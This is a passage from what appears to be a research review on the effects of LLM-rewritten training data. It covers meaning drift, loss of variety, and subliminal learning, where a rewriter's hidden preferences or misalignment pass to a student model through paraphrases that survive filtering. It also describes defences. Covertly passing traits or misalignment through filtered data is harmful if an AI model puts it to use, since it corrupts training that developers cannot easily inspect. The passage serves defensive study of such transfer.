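The paper also claims that the distortion persists when the models make only minimal edits. But the prompt for this condition was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which is a good test of ordinary rewriting but not of minimal editing, because a model that followed it had no reason to keep the student's sentences. The vocabulary scores for these revisions averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, higher than Claude's score for a general revision.

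### Length and tone in rewritten arguments

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) examined length and tone more closely. They prompted language models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then compared each original with its revision on 57 measures. Two of the six models produced barely legible text, so the analysis covers the other four.

The models shortened the longer texts by about 5–37% on average, depending on the dataset, and lengthened the very short ones by about 40%. Rewriting may therefore make answers more similar in length even if the overall average hardly changes. That would make instruction data worse, because more complicated questions should get longer answers.

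When Llama 3.1 70B rewrote the texts, 335 became at least 20% more negative in tone on a sentiment scale, 211 became at least 20% more positive, and 203 changed less. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the average score fell only from 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a developer who checked only the average would miss most of them. The percentages exaggerate some small changes, however, because a tiny shift can move a text that starts near zero past the 20% mark.

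Llama also merged sentences, between three and eight times per essay on average, and fewer sentences gave a premise after rewriting. Some premises may have survived inside longer sentences, since the count allows only one role per sentence. When a student had cited references, Llama sometimes added invented ones.

Huber and Niklaus nevertheless conclude that the meaning did not change and that the rewriting mostly worked. Two reviewers, who didn't know which text was which, preferred the improved version 79% of the time. But they judged which text was better, and a text can improve without staying faithful to the original. The prompts asked for improvement, so some of the changes may have been intended. Still, an invented reference is a serious fault in training data, even if the essay reads better.

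### Loss of variety between authors

A rewriter can preserve the meaning of every text and still make the collection more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of the writing in each text and measured how much the scores varied.

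The paper's main comparison covers two prompts, one to rephrase the text and one to correct its syntax and grammar. Variance fell by 16–51% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, and it fell most when Llama rephrased the stories. In the remaining combination, Llama's grammar correction of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%.

The researchers then tested whether rewriting hides information about the author. They trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group and political affiliation from original texts, and applied them to rewritten texts. The table gives the F1 scores. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows the share of each classifier's advantage over random guessing that rewriting removed.

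| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Morality | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers weren't very accurate to begin with, so the drops of five to nine points mean that rewriting removed a large part of what they could detect. As in the native-language study, the researchers didn't retrain the classifiers on rewritten text, so some of the signal may have survived. The errors were also skewed towards labelling the writers of rewritten texts as older, male or Democratic.

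Whether this loss matters depends on which part of the data a developer rewrites. In a dataset like LIMA, rewriting the answers may even be useful because it hides the writers' personal traits, but rewriting the instructions would remove some of their intended variety.

### Narrower prompts and fidelity checks

These findings may be due to prompts that were too broad. Abdulhai and colleagues' results support this explanation for the changes in meaning. Without the expert feedback, asking for only grammar revisions changed the essays' embeddings much less than asking for a rewrite of similar length.

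| Prompt, without feedback | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite at a similar length | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Revise for grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |

The narrower prompt reduced the shift by a factor of about nine for Gemini and five for GPT-5 mini. On a second embedding measure, adding the feedback roughly tripled the shift from grammar revision, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The feedback discussed claims and evidence as well as wording, so the models received conflicting instructions. The paper's claim that models change the meaning even when they should only correct grammar therefore depends heavily on this extra text. A developer can avoid the problem by leaving out any material that could lead the rewriter to improve the content.

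Narrow prompts seem to protect variety less well. In Sourati and colleagues' experiment, the grammar prompt still reduced the variance of writing complexity by 18–25% in five of six cases. GPT-4o also repaired typos even when instructed to change nothing else. Some remedies, such as ReAlign, can't use a narrow prompt because they have to reorganise the whole answer.

A developer can also compare each rewrite with its original and discard those that differ too much. Sourati and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings and found that 87% of scores were above 0.95, where 1 means identical embeddings. Most rewrites would have passed a strict threshold, even though the collection had become more uniform. Comparing one pair at a time can't detect this, because each text may change only slightly while all of them move towards the same style. It may also miss a single reversed word, such as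 "unable" in the degree example.

Checks for specific faults are more promising. A script can confirm that names, numbers and references match the original, and a person or a second model can look for reversed claims. Developers can also compare the spread of lengths, layouts and vocabulary across the dataset before and after rewriting. Another check is to reverse the change with a second rewrite, as Reber and colleagues did, which should restore each text to its original state. When they changed the sentiment of chatbot answers and then changed it back, the distribution of rewards still differed from the original. A developer could run the same test on a sample before rewriting the full dataset, measuring typos, list frequency or any other quantifiable trait instead of the reward.

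## Preferences passed on through faithful paraphrases

A model trained on rewritten text can acquire one of the rewriter's preferences even if every rewrite keeps the meaning of its original. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, although the data never mention the trait.

Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to tell a model that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and threw out any output that referred to the trait. After training on the remaining numbers, a copy of the same model chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

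Instruction data consists mostly of sentences, which have meaning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* whether a preference can also pass through sentences when the rewriter has to keep their meaning.

### Five animals and a neutral rewriter

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. It was told in its system prompt that it loved a particular animal, thought about it all the time and should "imbue" its answers with that love, but it was asked to return only a faithful paraphrase.

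GPT-4o mini scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "fins" for dolphins. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

For the control, GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased the same sentences without a system prompt, and another copy was trained on these paraphrases. Each model then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the animal in question.

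| Animal | Before training | After neutral paraphrases | After paraphrases by a rewriter told to love the animal | Difference between the last two, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
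| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

The effect was large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and not significant for owls. The p-value for wolves was 0.026, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five animals. Preferences for dogs and flies did not transfer at all in an earlier version of the experiment, which used a different paraphrasing instruction.

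Neutral paraphrases alone raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points and for elephants by 2.8. Without this control, the researchers would have attributed the whole rise for elephants to the rewriter's preference, but about half of it came from training on GPT-4.1 nano's paraphrases regardless of that preference. The comparison rules out Claude's sentences, the filtering and the general effect of training on GPT-4.1 nano's writing as explanations for the differences in the last column.

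The comparison with the neutral rewriter doesn't show that the particular animal in the prompt matters, because the neutral rewriter had no system prompt. A better control would be a rewriter told to love a different animal. If paraphrases by an eagle-loving rewriter also made the student choose dolphins more often, the signal would be less specific to dolphins than it looks.

The intervals reflect variation between questions, not between repeated experiments, and the researchers seem to have trained only one model per condition. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the result depended heavily on the random seed used to generate the data in number experiments with open models. However, Gisler and colleagues got similar results for dolphins and eagles with a second set of sentences, so these two effects are probably not due to chance.

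### When the sentences insult the animal

The second set contained 1,000 sentences against dolphins and 1,000 against eagles, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." GPT-4o mini accepted 54% of the dolphin-loving rewriter's paraphrases and 39% of the eagle-loving rewriter's, compared with about 84% for the unrelated sentences. After training on the accepted dolphin paraphrases, the student chose dolphins in 52.5% of its answers, 18.1 percentage points more than the control. After training on the accepted eagle paraphrases, it chose eagles in 26.3%, 12.8 points more than the control.

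The insults seem to have had almost no effect, so the result doesn't show that the hidden signal overpowered them. After training on neutral paraphrases of the same sentences, the preference for dolphins went from 31.8% to 34.4% and the preference for eagles from 14.0% to 13.5%. Neither change is significant. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that opposing content might block the transfer in a task that puts more pressure on the model's opinions.

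The insults may have had so little effect because of the format of the training examples. Each instruction included the original sentence, and only the paraphrase counted towards the loss. The student could therefore predict the insult from the instruction, so it mainly had to learn the wording. In ordinary instruction data, the original answer doesn't appear in the instruction, so hostile content might have more influence.

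GPT-4o mini accepted some paraphrases that changed the original meaning. GPT-5 mini rescored samples of the paraphrases and rejected 1–2% of those that GPT-4o mini had accepted. Among the rejected paraphrases of hostile sentences, the researchers found seven about dolphins and two about eagles in which the rewriter had softened or reversed the criticism, for example by changing "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters". So few cases can hardly explain a rise of 18 points, but nobody checked whether the paraphrases that both judges accepted were faithful.

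A slight shift in tone across all the sentences is harder to rule out by judging one pair at a time. In paraphrases of unrelated sentences, the eagle-loving rewriter used "countless" 24 times and the neutral one once. But the training set contained about ten paraphrases of each original, so a few sentences could account for the whole difference. The researchers did not test such differences statistically.

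### Beyond one model and one kind of preference

The main experiment covers only GPT-4.1 nano, animal preferences and a rewriter explicitly told to express its love for the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to another model and to real instruction data. A Llama 3.1 8B model told to love tigers paraphrased the Alpaca dataset, and a student trained on the filtered paraphrases also came to prefer tigers.

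An informal experiment from December 2025 tested a harmful trait instead, using a Llama model that earlier training had made broadly misaligned to paraphrase Alpaca. After training on the paraphrases, the student gave misaligned answers 5.5% of the time, up from about 0.3%. This is weaker evidence for subliminal learning because the rewriter often changed the advice itself. Even after filtering, the paraphrases averaged only about 80 out of 100 for alignment, so some bad advice may have remained.

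### How wording can carry a preference

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the transfer of preferences to divergence tokens, the points in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. For example, a rewriter told to love dolphins might write "often" where one told to love eagles would write "frequently". When the researchers excluded divergence tokens from the loss, the effect disappeared. An earlier proposal attributed the effect to linked tokens, where raising the probability of a particular number also raises the probability of an unrelated word such as "owl". But the researchers found that preferences still passed on when they left such tokens out of training.

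That finding comes from number sequences, and Gisler and colleagues did not test it on paraphrases. In the informal experiment, choosing paraphrases with many divergence tokens raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5.5% to 7.1%, which hints that the finding applies to paraphrases too.

Blank and colleagues explain how such small choices could add up to a preference. Let $h(s,x)$ be a model's internal activations for a system prompt $s$ and an instruction $x$. The teacher's prompt shifts these activations by an average of

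$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{trait}},x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

and training shifts the student's activations by

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x) - h_{\text{original}}(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

In their experiments, the two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the behaviour. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

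On this account, the shift makes the teacher favour owls and also slightly changes which numbers or synonyms it chooses. Filtering removes every mention of owls but leaves the altered choices. A student that starts from the same weights can predict those choices better by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls.

This also suggests why some preferences aren't passed on. For four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's shift to an untrained Qwen model did not make it choose the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either. Something similar could explain the uneven results for GPT-4.1 nano, but nobody has tested this.

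### Where the effect weakens or disappears

In open models, the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA at a range of ranks and found that the preference passed on best at an intermediate rank, about 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether the paraphrase result depends on LoRA.

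How much of the preference passes on also depends on the prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' Qwen models, trained with its default system prompt, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 12.9% when tested without it. Schrodi and colleagues likewise found that less of the preference passed on when the student's task prompt was worded differently from the teacher's. Gisler and colleagues trained the student with the same paraphrasing instruction they had given the rewriter. In an ordinary pipeline, the student gets the user's instruction instead, so the effect may be weaker.

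According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers observe subliminal learning most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Blank and colleagues' explanation predicts this, because the altered choices depend on the model's weights. They found that the shifts they measured in OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

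Natural language may carry preferences between models more easily than numbers do. In one 2025 experiment, a preference passed between different base models through answers to Alpaca questions, but the text still contained associations with the trait after filtering. Paraphrasing gives a model fewer chances to add such associations. In the informal experiment with misaligned rewriters, a Llama student became somewhat more misaligned after training on Qwen's paraphrases, but a Qwen student did not after training on Llama's.

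### Ten generations and related preferences

Developers also train models on the output of models that learned from generated text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed an owl preference through ten such generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct trained on lists of numbers from the previous one. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untrained model never did. The researchers chose two of the three chains because a large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so a typical preference may fade faster.

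Without the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every test question. Adding this shift to the untrained model, also without a system prompt, made it mention owls in 18.9% of its answers. A test of behaviour can therefore miss a preference that would show up under another prompt.

A test can also miss a preference by asking about the wrong thing. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on the output of a teacher with trait $z$ changes the probability of every possible answer $z'$:

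$$\text{gain}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

where $q$ is a question such as "What's your favourite colour?" A teacher told to love emerald, for instance, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 30 experiments with 30 teachers each, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of 900 cases, and in 508 of them it was a related one. Gisler and colleagues report only how often the student named the rewriter's own animal. The student trained on the owl-loving rewriter's paraphrases might have gained a preference for another bird without their noticing.

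### Choosing and testing the rewriter

Using a rewriter from a different model family should reduce the risk, although nobody appears to have tested this with strictly filtered paraphrases. It might not remove a trait that came from the source model, as the *Imprinting* results show.

In self-rewriting, the teacher and student are the same model, so a rewriter with no special prompt or extra training has no preference that the student lacks. Its paraphrases correspond to the neutral control, which changed preferences by at most 5.3 points. The risk of passing on a preference comes from differences between the rewriter and the student, such as a persona in the rewriter's system prompt, so a developer should keep the rewriting prompt plain. If the rewriter needs a persona, the developer could use the same description for inoculation prompting.

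The case for using several rewriters is more speculative. If only one of them has an unusual preference, mixing their output would dilute it, but Vo and colleagues leave open whether traits from several sources fade, interfere or reinforce one another. Several rewriters derived from the same model might also share the trait. Consensus decoding can keep a trait out of a model's answers if only a minority of the datasets for a task carry it, but a model can still learn the trait from any one of those datasets.

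Most defences require the developer to know the trait already. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find an unknown one by training the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They assume that the trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills in the datasets vary. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change to the weights and the matrix $S$ describes how much the changes vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

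$$S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose the changes average 10 in the direction of a skill, with a variance of 25, and 1 in the direction of the trait, with a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 0.4 for the skill and 100 for the trait. The trait scores higher because its change, though smaller, is more consistent. In tests with animal preferences, removing the estimated direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

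The method returns a direction even when there is no trait. A rewriter's ordinary style is probably also consistent across datasets, so the direction could reflect a stylistic habit, such as frequent use of lists. Egan and colleagues recommend exaggerating the change and reading the model's answers before deciding whether to remove anything.

Testing the rewriter directly is simpler, and Gisler and colleagues suggest it may still work as a safeguard when inspecting the data fails. A preference can be clear in a rewriter's answers to direct questions even if its paraphrases show no sign of it. The developer should use the exact system prompt used for the rewriting and ask about a wide range of subjects, since they don't know which preference to look for.

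The trained model needs testing too. A developer could train one copy on the rewritten data and another on the originals, then look for unexpected differences in their answers, including answers about related preferences. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's activations before and after training can also reveal an acquired preference. At least some of these tests should use the system prompt from training, because a preference may not appear without it.
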